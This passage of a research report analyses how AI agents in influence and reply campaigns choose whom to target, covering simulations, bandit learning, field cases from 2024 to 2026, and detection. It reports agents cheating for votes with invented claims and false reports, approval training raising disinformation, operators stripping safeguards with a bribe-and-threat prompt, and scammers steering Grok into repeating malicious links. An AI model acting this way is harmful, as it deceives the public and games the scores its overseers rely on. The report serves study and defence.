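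Ye and colleagues then rewrote the agents' bullet-point profiles as prose, keeping the facts the same. GPT-5.2 took the same type of action in 99.7% of matched decisions but chose the same target author in only 55.1%. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, the figures were 66.3% and 14.4%.

These figures overstate how often agents changed their choice of target. Two decisions counted as a disagreement even if neither involved a target, such as when an agent stayed silent both times. Once an agent acted differently in one run, the feeds in the two runs could differ, so later choices were not always between the same posts.

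The kind of people agents addressed also shifted consistently. With prose profiles, GPT-5.2 agents directed 5.15 percentage points more of their interactions at people with other opinions, while DeepSeek agents directed 7.35 points less. Gemini 2.5 Flash agents also directed more of their interactions at such people, and Claude Haiku 4.5 agents slightly less. A preference for large accounts that appeared under only one wording of the instructions would therefore be weak evidence about agents in general. Showing ten posts instead of five had little effect on the resulting network.

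### Whether fame attracts an agent with no reach goal

People often follow accounts that already have many followers, a pattern network scientists call preferential attachment. If language models do the same, an agent that isn't trying to reach a large audience could still end up replying to large accounts, because it would follow them, see more of their posts and reply to some.

In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) ran a related simulation while looking for ways to interest people in reliable news. They created 15,000 GPT-4o-mini agents, each with an age, gender and education, and told them to behave like ordinary Twitter users. At each of 20 steps, an agent saw 40 real tweets and could like, comment, repost or follow.

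Some agents saw two extra news posts in each feed at random positions. Another group saw the same posts under the names of celebrities such as Rihanna, LeBron James and Taylor Swift, with a verified label. A third group saw them under the original names, but in the first and third places in the feed. The published coefficients imply these changes in how often agents engaged with the news, compared with the first group:

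| Action | Under a celebrity's name | Near the top of the feed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Likes | 1.07 times | 11.5 times |
| Comments | 1.15 times | 4.0 times |
| Reposts | 2.7 times | 3.8 times |
| Follows | 5.0 times | 7.5 times |

A celebrity's name made agents five times as likely to follow the account but only about 15% more likely to comment. So fame seems to affect whom an agent with no reach goal follows much more than whom it answers. Following celebrities could still lead an agent to reply to them more later, on a platform that fills feeds with followed accounts. The simulation could not show this effect because the researchers drew every feed from the same pool, whether or not an agent had followed anyone.

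The comparison was also not between large and small accounts, since the original authors were well-known outlets such as Reuters and the New York Times. The feed did not show follower counts. Agents may have chosen a celebrity because the name was familiar, because the account was labelled as verified, or because the celebrity was a person instead of an organisation. The instructions also told agents that they might see posts from famous celebrities marked as verified, which could have drawn their attention to those posts.

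A post's position in the feed had a larger effect than fame on every type of action. Among agents that saw no extra news, 70% of engagement went to the first three of the 40 posts. Li and colleagues caution that people scroll through a feed while a language model receives it as one long text, and that models attend unevenly to different parts of long texts. The effect may therefore be stronger for agents than for people.

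If a platform ranks large accounts near the top, an agent that tends to pick accounts near the top would mostly reply to large ones, even if it had no preference for size. An exposure baseline for an AI agent therefore needs position weights measured on models, because weights based on how people read a feed could be badly wrong.

### A test that would settle the question

None of these studies changed an account's follower count while keeping everything else the same. An experiment with invented feeds could do that without access to a real platform.

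The evaluator would show an agent a feed of twelve posts by fictional accounts and let it reply to one or none. The accounts have to be fictional because a real celebrity's name may affect the model's choice, whatever follower count appears beside it. Each feed would include three accounts with 1,000 followers, three with 10,000, three with 100,000 and three with a million.

Software would assign each post 5, 50 or 500 likes, independently of the author's follower count. It would also independently choose whether the post was unrelated to the agent's subject, loosely related to it or directly about it. Each text would appear under accounts of all four sizes in different feeds, so that large accounts could not look more attractive because their posts were better written. Posts would appear in random order.

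Some combinations of follower and like counts might look suspicious, such as a million followers and five likes. Making every post only a few minutes old would make these combinations more plausible, and the evaluator could repeat the analysis without the oddest ones. All posts would show the same number of replies and none would show views, because an agent that can see a post's audience has less reason to estimate it from followers. A separate set of feeds would hide follower counts. If agents still preferred large accounts in those feeds, the design would have a flaw.

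Each agent would support the same harmless cause, such as longer opening hours for a public library, but would receive one of three goals:

- **None:** it knows its opinion and behaves like an ordinary user.
- **Reach:** it tries to get its argument seen by as many people as possible.
- **Persuasion:** it tries to change the mind of the person it answers.

The size of the target's audience should not matter under the persuasion goal. An agent that preferred large accounts as strongly under this goal as under the reach goal would therefore not be choosing them for their reach.

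The evaluator should use at least five current models from different developers, because the simulations so far used weaker models than those now available. Each model would receive the same instructions in two formats, to test for the kind of sensitivity that Ye and colleagues found. With 400 feeds for each combination of model, goal and format, the experiment would need 12,000 feeds, plus those that hide follower counts.

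The evaluator would then fit the choice model to the replies, with position in the feed as an extra feature. With 400 independent replies, the evaluator should be able to estimate the follower coefficient to within about 0.04. The estimate would be less precise if most replies went to the top of the feed or if the agent often declined to answer.

The evaluator should count those missing answers separately. An agent may refuse the task, or it may accept it and decide that no post is worth a reply. Li and colleagues excluded the 1,165 agents that never acted, which makes sense for measuring engagement but would hide refusals here. A campaign about library hours is harmless and should produce few refusals, so the evaluator should repeat the test with an openly deceptive political campaign.

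Refusals can distort a model's apparent preference if it refuses to reply to large accounts more or less often than to small ones. Suppose a model would choose a large account in 60 of 100 feeds, but declines half of those replies, perhaps because the accounts belong to politicians, and none of the others. Of the 70 replies that remain, 30, or 43%, go to large accounts. The evaluator could detect this by assigning the target in some trials and comparing refusal rates for large and small accounts. Those rates would not apply to an operator who uses a model with its safeguards removed.

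What counts as a preference needs a definition before the experiment begins, as Ye and colleagues recommend for simulations in general. A follower coefficient of 0.10 is a reasonable threshold, since it makes an account with a million followers twice as likely to get a reply as one with a thousand. A result would count as above or below the threshold only if its whole 95% confidence interval was on that side:

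| Follower coefficient | Do agents target high-follower accounts? |
| --- | --- |
| Above 0.10 with no goal | Yes, even when nobody asks for reach |
| Below 0.10 with no goal, above it with the reach goal | Yes, when the operator asks for reach |
| Below 0.10 for all three goals, with a strong effect of likes | No, they choose posts that are already active |
| Below 0.10 for all three goals, with a strong effect of topic | No, they choose relevant conversations |
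| Above 0.10 in one format or model and below it in another | It depends on the model or the wording |

If the interval included 0.10, the question would stay open until the evaluator collected more replies. A clearly negative coefficient under the reach goal would also mean that the agent does not target high-follower accounts, and might mean it expected their threads to be too crowded.

Even if the test clearly showed that agents do not target high-follower accounts, large accounts could still receive many of their replies, because choosing by likes often leads to those accounts. The test also would not show how an agent chooses after seeing how its earlier replies performed.

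## What happens when an agent learns from the reach it gets

An agent without data on how its replies performed has to rely on what its model already associates with reach, which may be wrong. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) compared real answers on an online platform with answers that language models wrote for four target levels of engagement. As the target rose, the models added more claims, evidence and step-by-step reasoning. But real high-engagement answers were more emotional and expressive, and explicit reasoning was associated with slightly lower engagement. The study was about what to write, but a model's associations about whom to answer could be just as mistaken, and performance data might correct them.

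The agent can learn from its results in several ways. It may keep a record of earlier replies and their views, and read it before choosing again. Separate software may track average views and give the agent a summary. The operator may also train the model on the results, in which case any preference it learns remains even if the record is lost.

### A bandit with two kinds of account

A repeated choice among options with unknown rewards is called a bandit problem, after "one-armed bandit", a nickname for the slot machine. With each choice, the learner gets a reward and information about only the option it chose. It therefore has to balance exploring (trying options it knows little about) against exploiting (choosing the option that has given the best rewards so far).

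In an invented example, replies to mid-sized accounts average 2,000 views. Replies to very large accounts average 500 before any reshare, but the account reshares one in 500 of them, which adds 200,000 views to that reply. The reshares raise the average by 200,000 ÷ 500 = 400 views, so a reply to a very large account averages 900 views, less than half the average for a mid-sized account.

Suppose an agent starts by sending 20 replies to each kind of account. There is a 96% chance that it sees no reshare, in which case it estimates about 500 views per reply to very large accounts and correctly prefers mid-sized ones. In the other 4% of cases, a reshare raises its average for very large accounts to about 10,500. If it always picks the kind with the higher average, it will keep replying to very large accounts until it has sent them 134 replies in total, when their average falls below the 2,000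 for mid-sized accounts. There is a 20% chance of a second reshare before then, which would prolong the mistake.

An agent that underestimates very large accounts may never correct the mistake. If the rare reshare brings a million views, it adds 2,000 to the average, and very large accounts become the better choice with an average of 2,500 views. But an agent that sees no reshare in its first 20 replies to these accounts will stop answering them and never find out. It would have to send them about 1,500 replies to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one reshare. Learners that commit early tend to undervalue options with rare large payoffs, because they keep testing an option they overestimate but stop testing one they underestimate.

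A standard remedy, the upper confidence bound rule, gives each option a bonus for being unfamiliar:

score = average views so far + *c* × √(ln *t* ÷ *n*)

Here *t* is the total number of replies, *n* is the number sent to that kind of account, and *c* is larger when rewards vary more. The learner picks the kind of account with the highest score. A kind that did poorly in its few trials keeps a large bonus, so the learner eventually tries it again.

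Sharing results between accounts also helps. If 100 accounts each send 20 replies to very large accounts, they can expect about four reshares among the 2,000 replies, and their combined average will probably be fairly close to 900. If each account learns alone, about four of them will wrongly come to prefer very large accounts. But if the accounts share only a list of their best replies, all 100 could make that mistake, because there is a 98% chance that a reply to a very large account will top the list, and the list leaves out the many that failed.

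### How language models handle such choices

Language models often stop exploring too early. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemma 2 models 50 turns to choose among buttons with unknown rewards. With 10 buttons, the two larger models tried an average of 65% of them and rarely tried a new one after the first ten turns. With 20, the largest models tried only 45%. The models' written reasoning about what to do was correct 87% of the time, but in 64% of those cases they still chose the button that had given the best rewards so far.

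*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) is a closer parallel to choosing whom to answer, because its agents chose between other agents. In each of 50 rounds, an agent delegated a task to one of two peers, one of which was better. Agents tended to settle on one peer within the first few rounds, and they frequently settled on the worse one. An upper confidence bound rule mostly chose the better peer. A reply agent that behaved like these models would stay with whichever kind of account did well in its first few replies, which in the invented example would usually be mid-sized accounts.

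Making a model's output more random does not seem to solve this. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) found that models learned slowly and chose rigidly between two options. More random sampling mainly changed how their behaviour looked and left the underlying strategy the same.

Models also seem to give rare events too little weight. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025), models and people both tended to choose options with lower expected payoffs, as if the rare outcomes hardly counted, and this tendency was usually stronger in the models. In one task, most of the models may also have relied on the latest result. Such a model might soon go back to mid-sized accounts after a celebrity reshared one of its replies, whereas an agent that followed its running average would need more than a hundred failures before it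 switched back. But if the reshare came among the model's first few replies, the tendency to commit early could keep it replying to celebrities.

These weaknesses may be less serious in current models, since Gemma 2 dates from 2024 and is far weaker than the best models of late 2026. Better information can help even a small model. In *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026), Qwen3-8B had to decide when to stop exploring and commit to an option. When it was told the odds and could reason before answering, it followed the optimal strategy in 94% of cases. But the operator of a reply campaign would have to guess the odds that a celebrity will reshare a stranger's reply.

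### Training on an audience's reactions

Schmied and colleagues trained models with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The models then explored more, but still not enough. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) found that models trained on bandit problems improved mainly by exploiting known payoffs in more sophisticated ways.

An earlier system did learn whom to contact, although it did not use a language model. In *Socialbots on Fire*, Le, Tran-Thanh and Lee (2021) trained a simulated bot on artificial networks and tested it on 90 networks built from the spread of real articles on Twitter. The bot won over many ordinary users before it turned to influential ones. It generally spread messages further than a rule that always chose the available user with the most followers, but it did worse when it had only about 50 followers.

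The simulation's assumptions favoured this order. A popular user could require three interactions before following a bot with few followers, while an ordinary user was more likely to need only one. The reward also depended on how long the bot lasted before a simulated detector removed it, so the bot was not choosing targets for reach alone. Le and colleagues measured which users followed the bot, but a reply can reach a celebrity's audience even if the celebrity never follows the account that posted it.

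More recent work has used audience reactions to teach language models what to write, but not whom to target. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open-weight models write competing posts about news articles. Twenty simulated readers, each with a different biography, chose between the posts, and El and Zou trained the models on the ones the majority preferred. In a second method, the models also learned to predict what the readers thought of each post.

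With the second method, Qwen3-8B won 57.5% of comparisons with its untrained version, and the share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% despite instructions to be truthful. Llama 3.1 8B won 52.4% of its comparisons, but its disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. The results also changed with the audience. When the readers had demographic profiles instead of biographies, Qwen's disinformation rose by 77% with the second method and fell by 12% with the first. Training for approval can make a model less truthful, but does not always do so.

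El and Zou's simulated readers always read both posts, so the models could not learn that some replies go unseen. El and Zou did not test what would happen if an operator let a model choose its targets and trained it on how many views its real replies got, but that training would reward good targets as well as good wording.

In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) used El and Zou's products and reader profiles to study agents that learn from memory. Marketing agents competed for simulated users' votes over 15 rounds. Each agent saw its own vote count and the previous round's most popular posts, and remembered the last five rounds. Suppose a reply agent with the same memory sent one reply per round, and one in 500 replies got a celebrity's reshare. At any given time, there would be about a 1% chance that the agent remembered such a reshare. It would usually forget how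 valuable one could be, unless it saw one in a list of popular posts.

More recent work hasn't tested whether agents learn to pick better targets either. In *Competing Influence in LLM Populations*, Nasim and Fay (2026) had two campaign agents adapt their messages to what the population was saying, but fixed the spending schedule in advance and chose the recipients at random. They also found that opinions shifted even without a campaign, and on some topics this accounted for a sizeable part of a campaign's apparent effect. An agent that judged its targets by whether people changed their minds could therefore count changes that would have happened anyway as its own successes.

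### Cheap replies and choices between posts

Cheap replies could make small accounts worth answering even if the agent doesn't learn from the reach it gets. This is an inference from costs that none of these studies tested. Suppose each view is worth $0.001 to the operator. A reply that takes $0.50 of a worker's time needs 500 views to break even, while one that costs $0.001 to generate needs only one. An operator who pays workers would therefore skip a post where a reply might get 50 views, but one who uses an agent could still profit from replying.

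An agent that can answer every relevant post hardly has to choose among them, so its targets will look much like the posts in its feed. A limit on how many replies each account can send would make it choose, because each reply to a small account would use up one that could have reached a larger audience.

Agents may also choose individual posts to reply to, rather than accounts as an operator would. An operator might tell workers to reply to everything a senator posts. An agent that reads a feed can reply to a post the senator made two minutes ago that has three replies, and ignore one from five hours ago that has 4,000, even though the senator's follower count is the same for both.

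The news simulation by Li and colleagues provides some evidence for this, although it had no campaign. In the simulation, a post's place in the feed affected agents' engagement far more than a celebrity's name did.

Learning would probably strengthen this tendency, though this is only an inference. In a contextual bandit problem, the learner sees features of each option before it chooses, such as a post's age and number of replies. An agent that has replied once to each of 1,000 accounts has little data on any one of them, but it may have learned that new posts with few replies bring more views. It can then apply that pattern to accounts it has never answered, with little need for their follower counts.

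### Crowded threads and misleading scores

If an operator runs many copies of the same model, they may all choose the same thread. In the earlier example of a local politician's post, a reply reached 2,000 of the 4,000 people who opened the thread. If 100 copies reply instead of one, the thread grows from 20 replies to 119 and each copy reaches only 336 people. Together they get about 33,600 views, but from at most 4,000 people. If each copy replied in a different but similar thread, with separate audiences, they would reach 200,000 people.

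Learning might not spread the copies out, because if they all share the result, they may all leave the thread and crowd into the next one. Different feeds and instructions would help separate them, but a shared feed may make agents more alike. *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026) found that agents' wording became more similar when they saw ranked feeds. It also found no reliable advantage in spreading a message across several sources when people saw it equally often. The study did not test how agents choose threads to answer, so it is still an inference that copies would crowd the same ones.

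An agent may also find ways to raise its score without reaching more people. If the operator counts likes or reshares from any account, an agent can score well by replying to other agents in the same campaign. The campaign agents in the 50-agent simulation already directed many of their comments at one another. An agent rewarded for total views could also favour a thread where the same few people repeatedly see its replies. Its targets would then reflect flaws in the score and be poor evidence of which accounts offer the most reach.

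Ye and Steinhardt saw agents cheat for votes after training some on harmful advice and insecure code and telling others to win at all costs. These agents invented product claims and customer endorsements, and filed false reports against competitors. Under the simplest rules, any report removed the competitor at once, which left more votes for the remaining agents without bringing in new readers. This is evidence that agents can exploit a scoring system, but applying it to how reply agents choose targets is an inference.

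Even an accurate count of reach can be a poor measure of whether a campaign is working. Olejnik and colleagues simulated two campaigns that had the same reach. In one, 29% to 34% of the exposures they analysed changed a civilian's simulated opinion, compared with 90% in the other. An agent that saw only the reach figures could not have told the campaigns apart.

### Why the targets may stay the same

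None of this will change the targets much if the operator chose them for political reasons. An operator who wants to intimidate a particular reporter will not let the agent switch to a gardening writer whose threads get more views, though the agent could still learn which of the reporter's posts to answer and what to write. Past campaigns often chose people for their role in a dispute, and operators will still have that reason when replies are cheaper or better informed.

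People also make the main decisions in simulated campaigns. In the study by Olejnik and colleagues, the researchers set the goal before the run begins, and the manager agent can revise only how the other agents pursue it.

Agents on real platforms may not learn much from feedback either. Moltbook, launched in January 2026, is a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested whether agents' later posts became more like their highest-rated earlier posts and less like their lowest-rated ones. They found no more change than when they shuffled the ratings at random.

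*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite for a different measure. In data on 148,000 Moltbook agents, agents posted more after their most upvoted post, especially if they were already popular. But older posts have had longer to collect votes, so an agent's most upvoted post may tend to be an early one. Most of its other posts would then come later even if votes had no effect on how much it posts. Agents' posts also matched their stated interests less after a highly upvoted post, but that match was already weakening over time.

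Instructions seem to have a clearer effect. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that Moltbook agents' posting volume and comment rates shifted when their instructions changed, and that strict rules could change behaviour overnight. These studies measured what agents wrote and how much, but not whom they answered. Most of the agents also had no campaign, so agents whose operator rewarded them for reach might learn more.

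The more freedom an operator gives an agent to choose targets, the more learning can change them. An agent that may answer only 40 named politicians can learn which of them to favour, but the campaign will still target politicians. If it may answer anyone discussing an election, it can choose from thousands of accounts, and what it learns could considerably change the typical target's follower count. A change in targets' follower counts during a campaign would not prove that an agent had learned, because people also change tactics. The Russian trolls that Linvill and Warren studied replied to prominent accounts when their own accounts were new, and later switched to retweeting mostly small ones.

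## Who chose the targets in AI reply campaigns, 2024 to 2026

The model that writes a campaign's replies may not have chosen which accounts to reply to. A reply under a senator's post looks the same whether a person, a script or a model picked the senator. Most of the evidence about who chose comes from instructions that leaked into models' posts, requests that operators typed into ChatGPT, and what operators told reporters.

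### Models that only wrote the replies

*Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024) describes a network of at least 686 X accounts that only posted replies. Between January and September 2024, the accounts posted more than 130,000 times, using a language model to write in the voice of conservative Americans. They supported Donald Trump, took sides in two Republican primaries and attacked a World Health Organization treaty on pandemics. Many replies were about sport, which Linvill and Warren think was camouflage.

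The model sometimes printed parts of its instructions by mistake. The leaked parts included instructions to write from a right-wing perspective, keep to a character limit, leave out hashtags, avoid repeating the original tweet and, in one case, not mention Israel. These instructions all concern wording. The reference to an original tweet implies that something other than the model had already selected the post before the model began to write, but none of the leaks shows how it was selected.

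The network's topics suggest that an operator made the main choices. The accounts posted over 2,800 times about a House primary in Arizona and over 1,200 times about a Senate primary in Ohio. They also posted about North Carolina's voter ID law in three separate bursts. A model that was free to seek out widely read political posts in a presidential election year would have had little reason to focus on an Arizona primary. A script that searched for the candidates' names, or worked through a list of accounts, could easily have produced this pattern.

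Linvill and Warren give no follower counts for the people who received the replies. They call Senator Tammy Baldwin a target because the replies were about her, but the original posts could have come from anyone discussing her race. At least one reply did go to a senator's own account, in May 2024, when an account in the network told Sherrod Brown that it was an AI language model trained by OpenAI. Linvill and Warren think the operator wanted to make candidates and causes seem more popular than they were, which doesn't require replying to famous people.

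A smaller campaign addressed politicians directly. According to the Digital Forensic Research Lab's *Inauthentic X accounts targeted American and Canadian politicians amid student protests* (December 2024), more than fifty accounts replied to Joe Biden, Ted Cruz, Lindsey Graham and other American politicians in April and May 2024. The accounts accused Qatar of paying for protests at American universities. Eight of them complained about foreign influence under posts by Congressman Dan Crenshaw. Replies to Canadian politicians warned about Islamism instead, and five accounts with Indian names wrote to politicians in India.

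The clearest signs of AI in this network are the profile pictures and an image of an elephant in a classroom, with meaningless Arabic lettering on its headband. The text may not have come from a model. Different accounts posted identical sentences under different posts, sometimes seconds apart, which suggests the messages were prepared in advance.

Somebody had also matched the messages to the countries, so the operator probably planned the targets too. The targets ranged from the American president to ordinary members of the Canadian parliament, a range that political office explains better than follower count does. But DFRLab also found replies to what it calls popular accounts, and the operator may have picked those for their audiences.

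At least twelve of the accounts promoted a website that Meta and OpenAI had connected to STOIC, a marketing firm in Tel Aviv. The two companies had already blamed STOIC for a campaign against Muslims in Canada. According to press investigations, Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs funded that campaign. DFRLab considers a link between the networks possible but hard to prove. STOIC was one of five operations in OpenAI's 2024 report on propaganda. All five used AI to produce content or work faster, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds actors from Russia, China, Iran, and Israel...*. Neither use requires a model to choose targets.

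Some operators' requests to ChatGPT show whom they chose to target. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. One group likely belonged to a social media team at a private company working for Chinese provincial governments. Its members asked for short comments insulting Li Ying, a dissident known as Teacher Li, to send to his team's X account. They also tried to harass several other Chinese commentators. In these cases people picked the recipients before the model wrote anything, apparently because of the recipients' politics.

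The same group had ChatGPT extract usernames, add X or YouTube links and format the data for worksheets. The group may have been preparing a contact list, but OpenAI does not say what the worksheets were for. The group also had ChatGPT edit a work report about Facebook that proposed repeated tests of topics, formats and audiences, so people were also responsible for learning from the results. Much of the group's other output had no target in the sense used here. For example, its complaints that data centres were raising electricity bills appeared on X with hashtags and links to news stories.

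An Israeli network for hire followed a fixed rule that sent most of its comments to accounts its operators already controlled. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes 215 Facebook accounts and 1,044 Instagram accounts that worked in eight countries, probably for several clients. Some posed as local news outlets or activists, and clusters of automated accounts used AI to write relevant comments under their posts to make them look popular and increase their reach. The operators called this arrangement "Mother-Child". A small cluster also commented on Facebook about New York's mayoral campaign.

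An Iranian network in the same report commented on posts by real news organisations in Azerbaijan. Meta found AI-generated images and videos in the network, but did not say that AI helped choose the news organisations.

### A service that let Claude decide

In April 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that a commercial influence service had used Claude to help run more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook. Claude wrote material for the accounts and decided whether each one should comment on, like, reshare or ignore particular posts by other users, based on the political aims of the service's clients.

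This is the best-documented field case of a model helping to choose targets. But a model that judges posts one at a time can only accept or reject what the software shows it. If the software had collected posts only from cabinet ministers, every target would have been a minister, even if Claude had ignored nine in ten of the posts.

The criterion Anthropic described was political fit, which belongs with topic fit in the choice model and is separate from the author's following. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real users. A campaign that answered only celebrities would have had trouble finding that many, so ordinary users probably received much of the attention. Anthropic thought the service aimed for sustained engagement rather than viral posts, which would give a model less reason to look for the largest audience.

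### Accounts run by agents in 2026

Groups in Iran, China and Israel built agents from freely available Chinese models and deployed hundreds of them, according to a New York Times investigation published on 18 September 2026 and summarised in The Express Tribune's *Iran, China used AI agents in novel influence campaigns* (2026). The agents set up fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled them with posts about politics and coordinated their interactions. American officials and researchers called these some of the first known cases in which agents built on Chinese models handled nearly all of an influence campaign, but considered the campaigns relatively crude.

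The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans living in major cities. They posted memes, criticised the Republican Party and tagged journalists and politicians. Nearly 80,000 people followed the accounts, which were active in the first half of the year.

Meta had probably described the same campaign three weeks earlier, as the fake Americans, memes, anti-Republican messages and tagging all match. It reported removing 4 Facebook and 31 Instagram accounts that originated in Iran. About 79,400 accounts had followed at least one of the Instagram accounts. But Meta attributes the work to "operators", who tagged journalists and politicians to solicit collaborations on content, and it describes only some of the content as AI-generated. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) reports that the operators also sent direct messages to prominent political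 figures and news outlets.

The two descriptions could both be right. Meta may use "operator" for whoever is behind an account, no matter how much of the work software does. Meta also sees mainly what happens on its own platforms, while the intelligence agencies and security researchers who traced the campaigns may have seen the software behind the accounts. Or the hundreds of agents may have belonged mostly to the Chinese and Israeli campaigns, since Meta found only 35 Iranian accounts.

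The campaign is good evidence that AI-assisted accounts addressed prominent people, but not that a model chose them. Even if agents did the tagging, their operator may have told them to approach journalists and politicians or given them a list of names. Reach is a plausible motive because the network sought collaborations, and a journalist who accepted could have put its content in front of a new audience. But neither Meta nor Axios gives follower counts for the people the accounts tagged or compares them with people the accounts didn't tag.

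IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company founded by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group, may have left more of the choice of targets to its agents. Its co-founder Maor Sellek said that it had bought 10,000 social media accounts and handed them over to autonomous agents, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse*. Only about 1,000 of the accounts worked. The agents, which ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, commented on posts to boost engagement and joined discussions of Israel's coming election. They published content both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu.

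Sellek said that IntelEye does not run influence campaigns and was doing defensive research on how people could misuse models with weak safeguards. Content on both sides fits that explanation better than it fits a campaign for one candidate, but it would also fit an attempt to stir up argument. The other people in those discussions could not have known they were part of a test.

If the agents controlled the accounts, they may have been able to choose which posts to answer. But someone had directed them to the election, and neither The Jerusalem Post nor The Express Tribune explains how the agents found posts about it. The same model could have had quite different targets depending on whether it used a keyword search, a list of politicians or a platform's recommended feed. A company running an experiment should have kept records of what its agents saw and answered. If IntelEye published those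 records, outsiders could check whether the agents preferred large accounts.

### The response to the replies

Few of these campaigns got much of a response from real users:

| Campaign | What the AI did | Known response | Who chose the targets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 686 accounts on X, 2024 | Wrote replies | 2,453 reposts and 3,131 likes | Probably the operator, using keywords or a list |
| Replies about Qatar, 2024 | Made profile pictures and probably an image | 355 mentions of two hashtags | Probably the operator |
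| Service using Claude, 2025 | Wrote material and judged each post | Contact with tens of thousands of users, but no viral posts | Claude in part, from posts it was given |
| Two Chinese groups, 2026 | Wrote comments and made images | Little or none for most posts | The operator, at least for the named critics |
| Israeli network for hire, 2026 | Wrote comments | About 248,000 Instagram followers | A rule, mostly favouring the network's own accounts |
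| Iranian accounts, 2026 | Made some content and reportedly ran accounts | About 79,400 followers, no collaborations | Unknown |
| IntelEye, 2026 | Ran about 1,000 accounts | Not very successful, according to the company | The operator set the subject, but who picked the posts is unknown |

The 686 accounts received about one repost for every 53 replies and one like for every 42. The coordinated replies that Pote and colleagues studied averaged roughly 33 times as many retweets per reply, although those campaigns may have boosted their own posts.

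A typical reply from the network received several dozen views, although the accounts had an average of only 24 followers, most of them apparently fake. Nearly all the readers must therefore have found the replies in other people's threads. If the average was 40 views, the network collected about 5.2 million in total. View counts don't show how prominent the targets were, because a reply could get 40 views near the bottom of a senator's thread or near the top of an unknown person's.

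Engagement was also low in the other networks whose activity could be counted. The two hashtags about Qatar appeared 355 times, a total that fifty accounts could have produced by using them about seven times each. OpenAI placed the Chinese activity in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, which rates how far an influence operation spreads beyond its starting point. Clemson researchers checked a bot farm on X in August 2026 and found that most of its posts had no engagement.

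The follower totals in the table look better, but they measure the audience for an account's own posts, not its replies. A Meta spokesperson told Axios that none of the Iranian network's attempts at collaboration succeeded. Its memes are a more likely source of its followers than the journalists it tagged. The Israeli network had about three times as many Instagram followers, though it directed most of its AI comments at its own accounts. Meta does not say how many of either network's followers were real people interested in the content.

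An agent that learned from these results would have had some reason to stop approaching prominent people. In the Iranian campaign, those approaches would have earned it no collaborations, while the meme accounts kept gaining followers. Meta estimated that the campaign had "moderate" reach, and a Meta spokesperson called the engagement "meaningful but limited", which is more than most state-backed campaigns achieve.

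However, the known campaigns may be worse than average. Linvill and Warren could identify the model behind the 686 accounts because its mistakes repeatedly revealed it, and a network whose model made fewer mistakes would have been harder to recognise. An agent that chose its targets well and wrote convincingly might therefore be missing from the table.

### Removed safeguards

Developers train most commercial models to refuse some harmful requests, and refusals can affect which accounts a campaign replies to. For example, ChatGPT refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks on Li Ying, but it wrote the comments about data centres and tariffs, which look like ordinary political opinion if nobody knows who requested them. An operator who relied on ChatGPT might therefore have found it easier to join a debate about electricity prices than to harass a dissident.

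In the campaigns described by The New York Times, the operators had mostly removed the models' built-in safeguards against fake profiles and manipulation, according to Adelson (2026) in *מטריד ומסוכן במיוחד*, a report for the Israeli news site ynet. They could do this because the models were free to download and change. A company can ban a customer who misuses a model on its own servers, as OpenAI did with the Chinese groups, but it cannot switch off a copy on somebody else's computer.

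The operator of the 686 accounts had made a similar move two years earlier. The network seems to have started with an OpenAI model and switched in June 2024 to Dolphin, a model modified to refuse fewer requests. The operator apparently also used a prompt by Dolphin's creator that promised the model a $2,000 tip each time it obeyed and threatened harm to kittens each time it refused. Even then, at least one post was a refusal. The network's output rose sharply from mid-June. The change of model may have helped, but the first presidential debate was also approaching.

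Removing a model's safeguards lets a campaign reply to targets the model would have refused to address. It could also change how the model judges posts in general, but none of the investigations tested that.

### A chatbot as the amplifier

In 2025, scammers also aimed replies at Grok, the chatbot that answers questions publicly on X, and got it to repeat malicious links, according to the security company Guardio Labs. People devised the scam and chose Grok as the target. Their success depended on Grok answering strangers, which very few celebrities do.

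In the earlier formula for a reply's audience, a prominent person's reshare could be valuable but was unlikely. A chatbot is likely to answer, but the benefit is different. Grok answers in the thread where it was asked, so its audience depends mainly on how many people read that thread. Its answer can also make a link look trustworthy because Grok is X's own chatbot. Neither benefit depends much on Grok's follower count, so an agent that learned from results could come to favour chatbot accounts without any preference for fame.

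### Whether the campaigns change opinions

DiResta (2026) argues in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that it is still unclear whether those campaigns influence public opinion. The field cases support the claim about quantity. One network posted 130,000 replies that responded to what other people had written, probably for far less than a staff of human writers would have cost. The evidence on quality is more mixed, because the same network sometimes posted its own instructions.

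The investigations of these campaigns counted likes, reposts, views and followers, but none measured opinions. The r/changemyview experiment did record changed minds, but the people there had asked for counterarguments, unlike someone who scrolls past a stranger's reply under a senator's post.

A platform that kept records of who saw a campaign's replies could survey those people and similar users who had not seen the replies, then compare the two groups. It would need roughly 10,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a shift of two percentage points in support for a candidate. To detect a shift of a tenth of a point, it would need nearly four million in each, which is probably more people than the 686 accounts reached. The survey could rule out a large effect, but it would leave DiResta's question open for effects so small that they could matter only in a very close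 election.

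## Detecting and limiting reply campaigns

Pote and colleagues used Twitter's archives of state-backed operations to build two classifiers for detecting reply campaigns. One identifies tweets targeted by a coordinated reply attack, and the other identifies which of the accounts replying to those tweets belong to the operation.

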